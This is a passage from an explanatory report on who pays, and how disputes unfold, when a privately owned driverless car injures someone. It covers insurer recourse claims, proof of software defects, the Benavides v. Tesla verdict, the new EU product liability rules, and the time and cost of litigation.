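A buyer may also have given up the right to bring that claim in court. *Tesla's Safety Lawsuits Never Reach Courts Because Of The Fine Print* (Chemello, 2026) reports that all new Tesla sales contracts contain a clause sending disputes to a private arbitrator unless the buyer opts out by letter within 30 days. Most buyers don't know they can opt out. The pedestrian, who signed nothing, can generally still go to court. An arbitrator and a jury could then reach opposite conclusions about the same software in the same crash. Tesla might also invoke the clause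 if the owner's insurer brings a recourse claim against it.

Sales terms can also limit what a buyer recovers. Tesla's terms for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) make drivers "always responsible" for safe operation and exclude "incidental, special or consequential damages". These terms are for driver assistance, and the first makes little sense in a car that nobody can drive. A similar damages exclusion in a Cybercab contract might block the owner's claim for a rental car or lost business. It would be less likely to block the claim for his wrist injury, because such limits are presumptively unfair under US sales law when they apply to personal injuries from consumer goods.

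### Premiums and the policies on sale in 2026

After a driver causes a crash, the insurer usually raises that driver's premium, because the crash suggests that the driver is riskier than average. A crash caused by a software error is not evidence that the owner's car is worse than others with the same software, so the insurer has a better reason to raise premiums for every owner of that model than for this owner alone. An owner who paid a surcharge could reasonably dispute it, especially if the insurer later recovered its payout from the manufacturer.

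Consumer Watchdog expected insurers to cite new risks and costlier repairs to justify charging more. It also feared that they would use data from the cars to avoid some customers and charge others as much as possible. It wanted to keep the protections of Proposition 103, a 1988 California ballot measure that limits insurance rates and emphasizes a motorist's safety record in setting them. But an owner who never drives has no recent safety record, so a regulator would have to decide whether the software's record could replace it.

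The best-known discounts so far are for cars that a human supervises. PYMNTS reports that Lemonade charges Tesla drivers about 50% less per mile when Full Self-Driving is on. Roamly also charges less for those miles and uses the car's data link to identify them, according to Scott. The human remains liable as the driver in both cases, so an owner can infer little from the discounts about the cost of insuring against strict liability for a driverless car.

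Roamly's separate Cybercab policy is closer to the case of the pedestrian. Owners who already insure another car with Roamly can add a Cybercab to the same policy, with cover from the first day of ownership. Roamly monitors policies and trips in real time, which might help it establish quickly where the car was going and whether the trip was paid. The monitoring relies on a data link from Tesla, which Roamly might later have to sue.

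Insurers are still unsure what to charge. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reported that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found Waymo's crash data promising but narrow. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies wants credible figures on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before insurers price automated miles differently.

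According to Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026), a leading underwriter has warned that fewer robotaxi injuries may not reduce insurers' losses proportionally in US courts. A single "nuclear verdict", an exceptionally large jury award, can wipe out the savings from many avoided crashes. It is unclear how far this applies to private owners, since juries may treat a household more gently than a technology company.

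Some insurers nevertheless want the owner's policy to pay first. Buchanan and Myers describe a 2021 paper in which the Travelers Institute, part of a large car insurer, argues that car insurance already compensates people relatively quickly and fairly, while relying on product liability alone would force them into long and complex litigation even over minor collisions. Travelers recommends compulsory insurance for autonomous vehicles, with higher limits to reflect their expensive technology. It has a commercial interest in keeping this business, but it is right that people should not need a software expert to claim for minor damage.

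Travelers would also keep recourse claims, because they give manufacturers a reason to build safer cars. McLachlan and colleagues describe much the same chain of payments as Travelers in their objection, but they count the claim against the manufacturer among the costs.

### From the insurer to the manufacturer, and on to a supplier

Once the insurer has paid the pedestrian $300,000, it must decide whether to pursue the manufacturer. Suppose it sees a 50% chance of proving a defect and expects that, if it does, the court will assign the manufacturer 70% of the responsibility. The claim is then worth 0.5 × 0.7 × $300,000, or $105,000, before legal costs. On the same assumptions, a claim over a $20,000 collision is worth $7,000, which might not cover an engineer's report. Insurers would therefore tend to pursue serious claims and drop small ones, unless they could combine many small ones about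 the same fault.

If the owner has paid part of the $200,000 above the limit, he has a recourse claim too. He and his insurer might spend a year arguing about coverage and then have to sue the manufacturer together.

The manufacturer may blame a supplier. It might say that the front camera sent a blurred image. The camera's maker might reply that the part met its specification and the software should have rejected the image. Both could be right. McLachlan and colleagues note that two components can each be safe for their intended use and still create a danger in combination. Claims against suppliers should be rarer for a company that makes most of its own system than for one that buys its sensors and software. A contract that fixes each company's share of the liability in advance can prevent the dispute.

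The chain can also stop earlier if the manufacturer is also the insurer. Tesla launched its own car insurance in 2019 and General Motors did so in 2022. Buchanan and Myers point out that a manufacturer that insures the car has no need for a recourse claim, because it would be suing itself. Such an insurer would have the data and could write a policy to suit the car. But it would also have a reason to blame the owner when its own software might be at fault, and Consumer Watchdog already expected manufacturers to deny liability and blame the human.

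Fleets can shorten the sequence of disputes in a similar way. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) reports that Allianz Partners is developing insurance for Waymo's planned European service that includes both motor fleet and product liability cover. If the same insurer covers a crash under both, it gains little from arguing about which one applies. A household that buys its own policy is much more likely to face the full sequence.

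### Counting the disputes

A simple formula gives the average number of disputes per crash. Every crash in the count produces one claim by a victim. Let *a* be the chance of a coverage dispute, *r* the chance of a recourse claim, and *s* the chance that a recourse claim leads to a supplier claim. The average is

1 + *a* + *r*(1 + *s*).

Nobody has measured these chances for privately owned autonomous vehicles, so the numbers here are illustrative. If *a* is 0.1, *r* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.4, each crash produces 1 + 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.8 disputes. A hundred crashes would produce 100 victims' claims, 10 coverage disputes, 50 recourse claims and 20 supplier claims. The recourse rate matters most, because each recourse claim may lead to a supplier claim. The formula leaves out the owner's injury claim and arguments about premiums, so a serious crash could produce more disputes than the formula counts.

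For comparison, suppose a manufacturer-first rule makes the manufacturer pay for every crash its car causes, without proof of a defect. The owner's liability policy then contributes nothing to the first payment. Suppose also that the manufacturer still seeks money from a supplier after 20% of crashes, and from an owner who neglected the car after another 10%.

| Rule | Calculation | Disputes per crash |
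|---|---|---|
| Owner pays first, recourse allowed | 1 + 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Owner pays, recourse abolished | 1 + 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Manufacturer pays first | 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 | 1.3 |

The manufacturer-first figure would rise to 1.5 if 40% of all crashes led to supplier claims, and further if manufacturers often fought their own insurers. It would still be below 1.8 unless these disputes became much more common. Under ordinary product liability, there might be few disputes per crash, but the victim would have to prove a defect before receiving anything.

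### If recourse ends, or crashes become rare

The figure of 1.1 points to a problem with the objection. McLachlan and colleagues criticize a plan to move all liability from the manufacturer to the owner, yet they expect owners and insurers to keep suing the manufacturer. If all liability had moved, those suits would fail and insurers would soon stop bringing them. The owner could still fight the insurer, but the rest of the chain of disputes would disappear. Their objection is stronger against a rule that makes owners pay first and leaves manufacturers liable for defects.

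Supporters of a complete transfer could therefore argue that it would produce the fewest disputes of the three rules. Insurers might contest coverage more often if they could not recover anything from manufacturers, but *a* would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.8 to bring the total back to 1.8. But manufacturers would no longer pay for harm caused by defects in their own products, and a pedestrian with damages above the owner's limit would have no one else to seek payment from.

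The number of disputes per crash also leaves out how many crashes there are. In the earlier illustration, human drivers had 1,000 crashes over a distance in which autonomous cars had 200. If human-driven crashes have the same 10% rate of coverage disputes and almost no recourse claims, they produce about 1,100 disputes. The autonomous cars produce 200 × 1.8, or 360. At these rates, automation reduces the total number of disputes if it prevents more than about 39% of crashes.

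The mix of disputes would change, however. Victims' claims and coverage disputes would fall from 1,100 to 220, while recourse and supplier claims would rise from almost none to 140. If each of those 140 cost more than about 6.3 times as much as a routine dispute, total spending would rise even with far fewer disputes. A case in which both sides hire software engineers could easily cost that much more than a claim that an insurer settles by phone.

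## What an insurer must prove to recover from the manufacturer

A recourse claim needs engineers because the insurer must prove much more than the pedestrian did. Under strict owner liability, she can collect $300,000 from the owner's insurer by showing that the car hit her and what her injuries cost. To recover any of that money, the insurer must show that the car was defective and that the defect caused the crash, then persuade a court to assign the manufacturer a share of the damages.

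### Getting the car's data

An autonomous vehicle records far more about a crash than an ordinary car does because it has to track everything around it to drive. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2019) points out that investigators can use recordings from its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to reconstruct a crash moment by moment. In the Austin crash, the insurer would want to know when the car detected the pedestrian, what it classified her as, and when it braked. It would also need the exact software version and map so its engineers could replay the crash in a simulator.

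The manufacturer holds most of the evidence the insurer needs. Under federal law, a car's owner owns the data in its event data recorder, a device that stores a few seconds of speed and braking readings around a crash. That law doesn't cover sensor logs on the manufacturer's servers. If the manufacturer refuses to share them, the insurer may have to sue and then demand them in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The manufacturer may object that the logs contain trade secrets.

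Disputes over crash records can be long. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a 2019 crash, Tesla repeatedly denied having some of the car's data until a specialist working for the victims' lawyers recovered it. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that in another Florida case, the family of a 19-year-old woman who died in a crash asked the court for sanctions that would end the case, alleging that Tesla had repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests. An insurer with a $20,000 claim will not pursue missing records for years, as lawyers will when someone has died.

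Early access to the data can also keep an insurer from bringing a hopeless claim. After a Tesla crashed into a Texas house and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. An insurer that knew this would have little reason to hire a software expert to look for a defect.

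### Two tests for a defective design

The insurer can use the recordings to establish what the car did, but it must also prove that a properly designed car would have done better. Courts have two main tests for this.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a car is defective if it is less safe in foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test suits a case in which the car ran a red light. Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), think most jurors would not expect a properly working autonomous car to break a traffic rule and cause a crash. The test is less useful when the car recognized a pedestrian slightly late at dusk, because ordinary consumers don't know how quickly it should have recognized one. Some courts won't apply the test to technology this complex.

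Most states use some form of the risk-utility test, under which the insurer must usually identify a reasonable alternative design. The court weighs the harm the alternative would prevent against its cost and any new dangers it would create.

The insurer's expert has to study how alternative software would perform across the manufacturer's fleet as well as in this crash. Suppose the alternative would prevent 30 pedestrian injuries a year across the fleet but also make the cars brake for shadows, causing 10 equally serious rear-end injuries. If the software costs little to install, the net reduction of 20 injuries is strong evidence that the existing design is defective. If the false braking would cause 35 injuries, the existing design is better, even though the alternative would have saved the pedestrian in Austin.

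The insurer has the advantage of hindsight. Marchant and Bazzi note that an expert who knows how a crash happened can nearly always suggest a change that would have prevented it, and that with software the change may be a few lines of code that add almost nothing to the cost of each car. Before the crash, the manufacturer had to choose among an almost unlimited number of possible improvements.

### Why being safer than a human driver is not enough

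Courts compare a design with a better design, so a low overall crash rate is usually a weak defense. When people sued General Motors over pickup trucks with side-mounted fuel tanks, the company argued that the trucks were slightly more dangerous in side collisions but safer overall. According to Marchant and Bazzi, juries largely ignored the overall figures and focused on side collisions. One jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages, although an appeals court later threw out the verdict.

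Courts have stopped Honda from defending its all-terrain vehicles by comparing them with snowmobiles and motorcycles. Marchant and Bazzi infer that courts will mainly compare an autonomous vehicle with other autonomous vehicles. They expect comparisons with human drivers to matter more when a jury considers punitive damages.

Casey uses history to argue against making the older technology the standard. In Chicago in 1916, horse-drawn vehicles had nearly seven times as many deaths per vehicle as cars had in 1997. If cars had needed only to be twice as safe as the horse and buggy, carmakers would have escaped design claims long ago.

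Whether an autonomous vehicle seems defective can depend on what it is compared with, as a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows. An Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across an unlit road. Marchant and Bazzi think a human driver would probably have hit her too. But the car had reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, which was enough time to stop, and Uber had disabled its automatic braking. The car looks no worse than a human driver, but much worse than the same car with its automatic braking switched on. The human operator, who was supposed to be watching the road, was watching a television show. Uber settled quickly with Herzberg's relatives, so no court decided whether the car was defective.

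### Software that changes after the sale

Courts generally judge a design by what was feasible when the manufacturer made the product. Florida has a statute to this effect. The rule is easy to apply to a fuel tank but harder to apply to driving software, which may change many times after the owner buys the car.

In the Austin crash, the insurer would argue that the pedestrian-detection update released nine days earlier proves a safer design was feasible. The manufacturer would reply that the update didn't exist when it built the car, and that it released the software as soon as it finished testing. US evidence rules usually stop claimants from using a repair made after an injury to prove a defect, but they would not exclude this update because it came before the injury.

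The insurer might also argue that the manufacturer should have fixed the problem sooner. A 2014 Brookings paper noted that manufacturers' legal duties are less settled after a sale than at the time of sale, and that manufacturers need to release safety fixes quickly but have to test them first. The insurer's case would be stronger if the manufacturer had held back a finished update for six months, and weaker if the owner had repeatedly postponed installing the update.

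Updates can also destroy evidence. Once the car has installed new software, a test drive no longer shows how the car behaved on the day of the crash. The insurer should immediately ask the manufacturer to preserve the old version, even if the insurer doesn't yet know whether the claim is worth pursuing.

### Proving that the defect caused the crash

Suppose the old software recognized the pedestrian one second late. At 15 mph, the car travels 22 feet in that second, then needs about 18 more feet to react and brake to a stop. If she came into view 33 feet away, a car that recognized her immediately would have stopped 15 feet short of her, but this one needed 40 feet and hit her. If she came into view only 15 feet away, both cars would have hit her, so the delay would not have caused the collision, though it might have made her injuries worse. Because the case can depend on a few feet, the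 insurer may need a crash reconstruction expert as well as a software engineer.

Several suppliers may have contributed to the delay. Marchant and Bazzi note that a component maker can avoid liability for a design defect by showing that its part was not defective, but that it may be hard to tell which part was responsible. The insurer can often leave this problem to the manufacturer, because the seller of a finished car is generally liable for defects in its components.

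A manufacturer could also accept liability in advance. In 2015, Volvo promised to accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Marchant and Bazzi assume that the promise covers only crashes in which the Volvo is somehow at fault, since otherwise people could deliberately hit a Volvo to have existing damage to their own cars repaired for free.

### Proving fault without finding the faulty code

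Casey argues that many writers exaggerate how hard this proof will be. A court can sometimes infer fault from the accident itself, under a rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself." In the English case that gave the rule its name, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a pedestrian, and the judge did not require the pedestrian to prove what had gone wrong inside. US product liability law allows a similar inference if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes.

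Lawsuits over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars are Casey's main precedent. The plaintiffs could not identify the precise software error even after extensive investigations, but an Oklahoma jury still awarded $3 million and Toyota moved to settle about 400 related cases. Casey also examined 86 crashes reported in California between January 2014 and September 2018 in which the cars were driving themselves. None led to a trial, and the driving system was at fault in only two.

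This evidence is less encouraging for an insurer than it first appears. A federal judge let one of the Toyota cases go to trial without requiring the plaintiff to find the faulty line of code. But the judge relied on the driver's testimony and other evidence, much of it from experts, whom the plaintiff had to pay. In the California crashes, humans were nearly always at fault, often for hitting the autonomous car from behind, which can be established without proving a software defect. The lack of trials also doesn't mean everyone agreed about fault. General Motors settled with the motorcyclist Nilsson even though the police blamed him for his crash.

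Courts also limit the inference. South Carolina does not recognize *res ipsa loquitur*. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* reports that a Florida appeals panel ordered a new trial in a case about a motorcycle that tipped over and injured a passenger. The trial judge had wrongly told jurors that they could infer the rider's negligence unless he proved otherwise. Even when an insurer relies on inference, the manufacturer may not have to prove that its car was safe.

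Marchant and Bazzi agree with Casey that courts will probably infer a defect when an autonomous car breaks a traffic rule and causes a crash. They are more worried about crashes that someone else starts. Because these cars can detect hazards better than people, a lawyer could argue after almost any crash that the car should have avoided it. They also expect jurors to be wary of unfamiliar AI and harsh toward companies that exaggerate its safety. They cite a rough estimate that manufacturers' liability could be 5% to 34% of the annual cost of owning an autonomous vehicle, before any increase in punitive damages. They conclude that manufacturers may need some protection, preferably through agreed safety standards that juries could measure a car against.

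Brookings saw no need for broad new laws protecting manufacturers from liability. It argued that courts had spent half a century adapting product liability law to new technology, and that electronic stability control had saved thousands of lives without raising insurmountable legal questions. It supported narrower laws, such as one protecting a carmaker when another company's self-driving kit fails.

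Casey's approach should work well for an insurer when the car ran a red light and nobody else did anything unusual. If a pedestrian stepped out suddenly or another driver swerved, the recordings would show the order of events, but the insurer would still need an expert to show that a better design was feasible. Brookings is probably right that courts can decide such cases, but they can still be expensive to litigate, and its paper appeared before there were crashes involving fully driverless cars to test that claim.

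### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The largest recent test of these rules is *Benavides v. Tesla*, which involved a driver-assistance system, so the human behind the wheel was still the driver. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. He bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

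The plaintiffs settled separately with McGee and took Tesla to trial. They argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, monitored the driver with a camera, and braked for hazards outside its lane. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025).

| | Full damages | Tesla's part |
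|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

The jury's percentages reduced only the compensatory damages. Punitive damages make up about 82% of what Tesla owes. An insurer could not have recovered any of them, because a recourse claim covers only what the insurer has paid. The huge awards that worry Marchant and Bazzi would therefore do little for insurers directly, though the threat of one might encourage a manufacturer to settle with the victim.

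The verdict supports Marchant and Bazzi's prediction about exaggerated safety claims. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, written from the defense side, explains that the judge let jurors consider punitive damages because of evidence about Tesla's marketing and testimony on design and warnings. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

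The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit was still pending in late 2026. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, argues that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that McGee was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the car's safety features, and that braking for objects outside the lane could cause false stops and rear-end collisions. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million.

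A trade association whose members hold nearly 63% of the US property and casualty insurance market also signed the Chamber's brief. Car insurers would benefit if recovering from manufacturers were easier, but the association also represents companies that insure businesses and may have to pay when those businesses lose product liability cases. Insurers as a group may therefore not want these claims to become easier.

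*Benavides* shows that a jury may find driving software defective even when the human driver was plainly careless. It is a poor guide to how a jury would divide responsibility for a driverless crash, because the *Benavides* jury assigned 67% of the blame to the driver. A Cybercab has no driver, so the manufacturer's share could be much larger unless the owner, the victim or someone else was careless.

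### Settling without losing the claim

Even if the defect is clear, in many states an insurer that settles with a victim can recover from the manufacturer only if the settlement also ends the victim's claim against the manufacturer. The Austin pedestrian has $500,000 in damages, so she would not want to release the manufacturer in return for the insurer's $300,000.

Texas is stricter than this, because its supreme court held in 1987 that a defendant who settles a victim's entire claim cannot then seek contribution from others. To preserve its claim against the manufacturer, the insurer might have to keep the manufacturer in the pedestrian's lawsuit and wait for a verdict, which would cause the delay that McLachlan and colleagues predict. A legislature that made owners strictly liable could avoid the problem by giving insurers an express right to pay first and recover later.

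### Claims that are too small to pursue

US litigants normally pay their own lawyers even when they win. Let *L* be the amount the insurer paid, *p* its chance of proving a defect, *m* the manufacturer's expected share, and *c* the cost of the case. Suing makes financial sense only if

*L* > *c* / (*p* × *m*).

With a 50% chance of success, a 70% share and an illustrative cost of $70,000, a claim is worth bringing only if the insurer has paid more than $200,000. If clear recordings raised the chance of success to 80% and cut the cost to $14,000, that threshold would fall to $25,000. Casey's approach could therefore make many more claims worth bringing, but a $20,000 collision would still be below the threshold.

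The cost of damage to the autonomous car itself is often harder to recover. Most states do not allow a product liability claim for damage a defective product does only to itself, so the buyer has to rely on the warranty. An insurer may therefore be able to recover what it paid to repair a van the car hit, but not what it paid to replace the car's own sensors.

An insurer could combine claims that involve the same fault. Forty claims from $20,000 collisions, each worth $7,000 at the original odds, would be worth $280,000 together. If one engineering study cost $100,000 and each claim cost another $2,000 to handle, the total would be $180,000. The insurer would gain $100,000 on average, though one bad ruling could defeat all forty claims.

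An agreement with the manufacturer could avoid most of this expense. The manufacturer might promise to supply crash data within a week and pay an agreed percentage of claims involving certain errors. An arbitrator would decide the rest, as already happens in many disputes between US car insurers. If the manufacturer paid 35% of every $20,000 claim, the insurer would receive the same $7,000 on average without hiring an engineer.

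The manufacturer may have little reason to agree, since insurers would otherwise drop most small claims and it would pay nothing on them. It would need something in return, such as lower premiums for its customers or predictable terms for large claims. A company trying to sell driverless cars to households might accept such a deal, because its customers need insurance and few insurers offer it.

### The new European rules

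The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules and makes several of these steps easier. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) explains that the directive treats software and AI systems as products. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning or gain features after its release. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by updates it controls or by its failure to provide updates needed for safety. Under these rules, the manufacturer in the Austin example could not escape liability just by showing that the software was acceptable on the day it sold the car.

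Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link. But once they present enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate and must protect confidential information, according to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*.

The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. A driverless car that runs a red light would probably meet the last condition. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. This could help in a case where the car recognized a pedestrian too late. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Faegre Drinker's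 *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on interpreting them.

An insurer that has paid a victim can claim under the directive if national law or a contract transfers the victim's rights to the insurer. It can then use the same disclosure rules and presumptions. The directive does not cover damage to the defective product itself or to property used exclusively for professional purposes, so an insurer that paid to repair a delivery company's van would usually need another legal basis.

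The rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. The original text said "after" that date, but a correction made the start a day earlier, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains. Older products stay under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a later substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. This could happen when a carmaker adds self-driving software to cars it has already sold.

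Member states must also write the directive into national law by December 9. Baird (2026) found that only three had done so by September and twelve more had drafts. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025. A directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties, so in a country that misses the deadline, an insurer may have to sue under the old national law. Courts would have to interpret that law in line with the directive as far as possible.

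## How long victims wait and what the disputes cost

When insurers and manufacturers argue over a crash, the delay harms the victim only if she is still waiting for money. Distinguishing two periods therefore helps to test McLachlan and colleagues' prediction that victims could wait many years. Time to payment runs from the crash until the victim has her money, while time to final allocation runs until the insurer, the manufacturer and any supplier have settled who bears the cost.

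Strict owner liability should get victims paid sooner in most cases, because they no longer have to prove a defect. But if the insurer then sues the manufacturer, it takes longer to determine who ultimately bears the cost.

### When the victim has to wait for the companies

In the Austin example, a coverage dispute can delay the insurer's whole $300,000, while a low policy limit delays only the part of the pedestrian's damages above the limit. Suppose the insurer pays its $300,000 after 6 months, and the pedestrian wins the other $200,000 from the manufacturer after 36 months. The average dollar then reaches her after 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 36 = 18 months, half as long as if the manufacturer paid everything. But if the owner has only the $30,000 minimum policy, the average is 0.06 × 6 + 0.94 × 36, or about 34 months, so strict owner liability saves her only about 2 months.

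If people can also drive the car themselves, as they can with Tensor's, the parties may first have to establish who was driving. If a law made owners strictly liable only for what the car does on its own, an owner who was driving carefully would owe nothing, so the insurer would have a reason to claim that this is what happened. The car's records could settle the question in a day if the manufacturer released them. They would help less if the crash came two seconds after the car signaled the human to take over, because the parties could agree on what the records show and still disagree about who was in control.

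### How long court cases take

Hardly any households own driverless cars yet, so the evidence has to come from ordinary lawsuits. The most useful comparison is Cohen's (2009) *Tort Bench and Jury Trials in State Courts, 2005*, which analyzed a national sample of US state court trials for the Justice Department.

| Trials in 2005 | Car crashes | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number of trials | 9,431 | 268 |
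| Median time from filing to verdict | 20.1 months | 29.0 months |
| Trials the claimant won | 64% | 20% |
| Median award to winners | $15,000 | $500,000 |
| Defendants who filed an appeal after losing | 3% | 33% |

The product liability column excludes asbestos cases, except in the last row. Product liability claimants waited about nine months longer for a verdict and won less than a third as often. Defendants who lost were about ten times as likely to appeal, which can add a year or more. But proving a defect may not account for all of the extra time. The awards suggest the injuries were far worse, and companies fight harder over $500,000 than over $15,000.

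These figures also leave out the time before anyone files a lawsuit, which can be long. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) cites a study of 1,452 medical malpractice claims, which took an average of five years from injury to closure.

Only about 4% of tort cases in 2005 reached trial, and most of the others probably ended sooner. In a bulletin on trials held in 2001, the Bureau of Justice Statistics cited an earlier study in which 73% of tort cases settled. The National Center for State Courts later examined 925,344 civil cases that ended in ten US counties between July 2012 and June 2013. Its report, available from IAALS (2015), a legal research institute at the University of Denver, classes 32% of the tort cases as settled, 39% as dismissed and 3% as decided by a judge, jury or arbitrator. The settlement rate has probably not fallen as much as these figures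 suggest, because courts often record settled cases as dismissed.

Those percentages cover torts of every kind. Using state court data, the Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group, reports that juries resolved between 0% and 2.08% of product liability cases in 2021, apart from five outliers. A reliable comparison of settlement rates in car and product cases is hard to find, and even the insurance industry lacks one. The Insurance Research Council's *Estimating The Value of Increased Litigation* reports that state courts do not produce comprehensive and consistent data on car crash lawsuits.

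Federal courts publish newer figures, but these combine everything from injury claims to patent disputes. In the year to September 2025, the median civil case took 15.6 months from filing to end, while the median for cases that ended without any court action was 5.1 months (U.S. Courts, *Table C-5*, 2025). The median wait for a jury trial to begin was 37 months (U.S. Courts, *Table T-3*, 2025).

A victim who settles with the owner's insurer could expect to wait months, or perhaps a year or two if the injuries are serious. A victim who has to prove a defect at trial could easily wait three years, or longer if there is an appeal. McLachlan and colleagues' "many years" is realistic for that smaller group. But those victims would wait just as long under today's product liability rules, so strict owner liability would not cause the delay.

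### What it costs to move a dollar

Polinsky and Shavell, professors of law and economics, also made the best-known estimate of what product liability costs to run. They concluded that getting one dollar to the victim of a product accident takes more than a dollar in legal expenses.

The estimate comes from other studies of how much of each dollar paid by defendants reaches victims. A national survey by the consulting firm Tillinghast-Towers Perrin found that 46 cents did. Studies of asbestos cases found 37 and 42 cents, studies of medical malpractice 40 cents, and a study of commercial claims in Texas 57 cents. When victims receive 46 cents, the other 54 cents go to costs, which amounts to $1.17 for every dollar victims receive, compared with about 75 cents when they receive 57 cents.

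Only one figure on their list, 40 cents, is for product liability as a whole. For the rest, they assumed in a footnote that product cases cost about as much as torts in general. Hensler, Vaiana and colleagues (1987) at RAND, a policy institute, had already warned in *Trends in Tort Litigation* that combining routine car claims, high-stakes claims such as product liability, and mass claims such as asbestos distorts the picture, because each type has its own cost profile. Product cases probably cost more than average, so the assumption may have made the estimate too low.

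Much of the evidence is also old. Kakalik and Pace's *Costs and Compensation Paid in Tort Litigation* (1986) found that claimants received about half of the $27 billion to $34 billion that Americans spent on tort lawsuits in 1985. More recently, the Institute for Legal Reform's *Costs and Compensation of the U.S. Tort System* estimates that claimants received 57% of the $429 billion spent in 2016. The institute belongs to the US Chamber of Commerce, which has an interest in showing that lawsuits are wasteful. Even so, its figure implies a cost of about 75 cents for each dollar claimants received, well below Polinsky and Shavell's estimate.

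### Whether the estimate fits claims between companies

A recourse claim differs from the cases behind these estimates because the insurer and the manufacturer both employ lawyers regularly and can agree to arbitrate. The insurer has already settled what the injuries are worth, so the companies may not need to argue about that again, but they do need software engineers to examine the driving system.

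*Measuring the cost of civil litigation* (Hannaford-Agor, 2013) describes a 2012 survey of experienced US trial lawyers about the time and experts a typical case requires. Of those who responded, 202 gave complete answers and 110 gave partial ones. The median estimated cost of taking a car crash case through trial was about $43,000 for each side, according to IAALS, compared with $122,000 for professional malpractice. The survey did not cover product liability because few lawyers regularly handle it.

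Malpractice is probably the better guide to a recourse claim, since both depend on experts who disagree about what a competent professional would have done. If the Austin insurer recovered 70% of its $300,000, or $210,000, the two companies together would have spent $244,000. That is $1.16 per dollar recovered, close to Polinsky and Shavell's estimate. The companies would spend far less if they settled early, but they would still spend $244,000 if the insurer lost at trial and recovered nothing.

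Insurers may often lose such cases. Langton and Cohen (2008), in *Civil Bench and Jury Trials in State Courts, 2005*, found that insurers suing to recover what they had paid for a client won only 28% of their trials. The sample included many kinds of recovery claims, and insurers may have settled their strongest ones. But if an insurer had a 28% chance of winning instead of the 50% in the earlier example, and the case still cost $70,000, it would need to have paid out about $357,000 to make suing worthwhile. The Austin insurer paid $300,000, so it would drop the claim.

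Another reason the estimate fits recourse claims badly is that Polinsky and Shavell measure the cost of getting money to victims. They count money that passes to a victim's insurer as a loss to the victim, and calculate that if she keeps only half of what she nominally receives, each dollar she keeps costs two dollars in legal expenses. In a recourse claim, the insurer keeps everything it recovers, so the legal costs bring no more money to the pedestrian, who has already received her $300,000. Those costs can be worthwhile only for other reasons, such as giving the manufacturer a stronger incentive to fix its software.

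### What the critics replied

Polinsky and Shavell used their estimate to argue that product liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products, including cars. They thought market pressure and regulation already made such products fairly safe, and that most victims had some insurance.

In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) mostly defended the benefits of product liability. They argued that many victims' insurance leaves large losses uncovered, so even a late or reduced payment can matter a great deal to them. They also said that the research was too limited to show that product liability fails to improve safety. On costs, they objected that Polinsky and Shavell had not seriously compared lawsuits with other ways of making products safer, such as regulation, which also costs money.

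Replying in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) pointed out that their critics had not discussed the size of the legal costs. They also denied wanting to abolish product liability for every widely sold product. The exchange therefore left their estimate largely unchallenged. The critics' point about alternatives is still good, because a high cost per dollar is a reason to give up a system only if another would achieve the same results for less.

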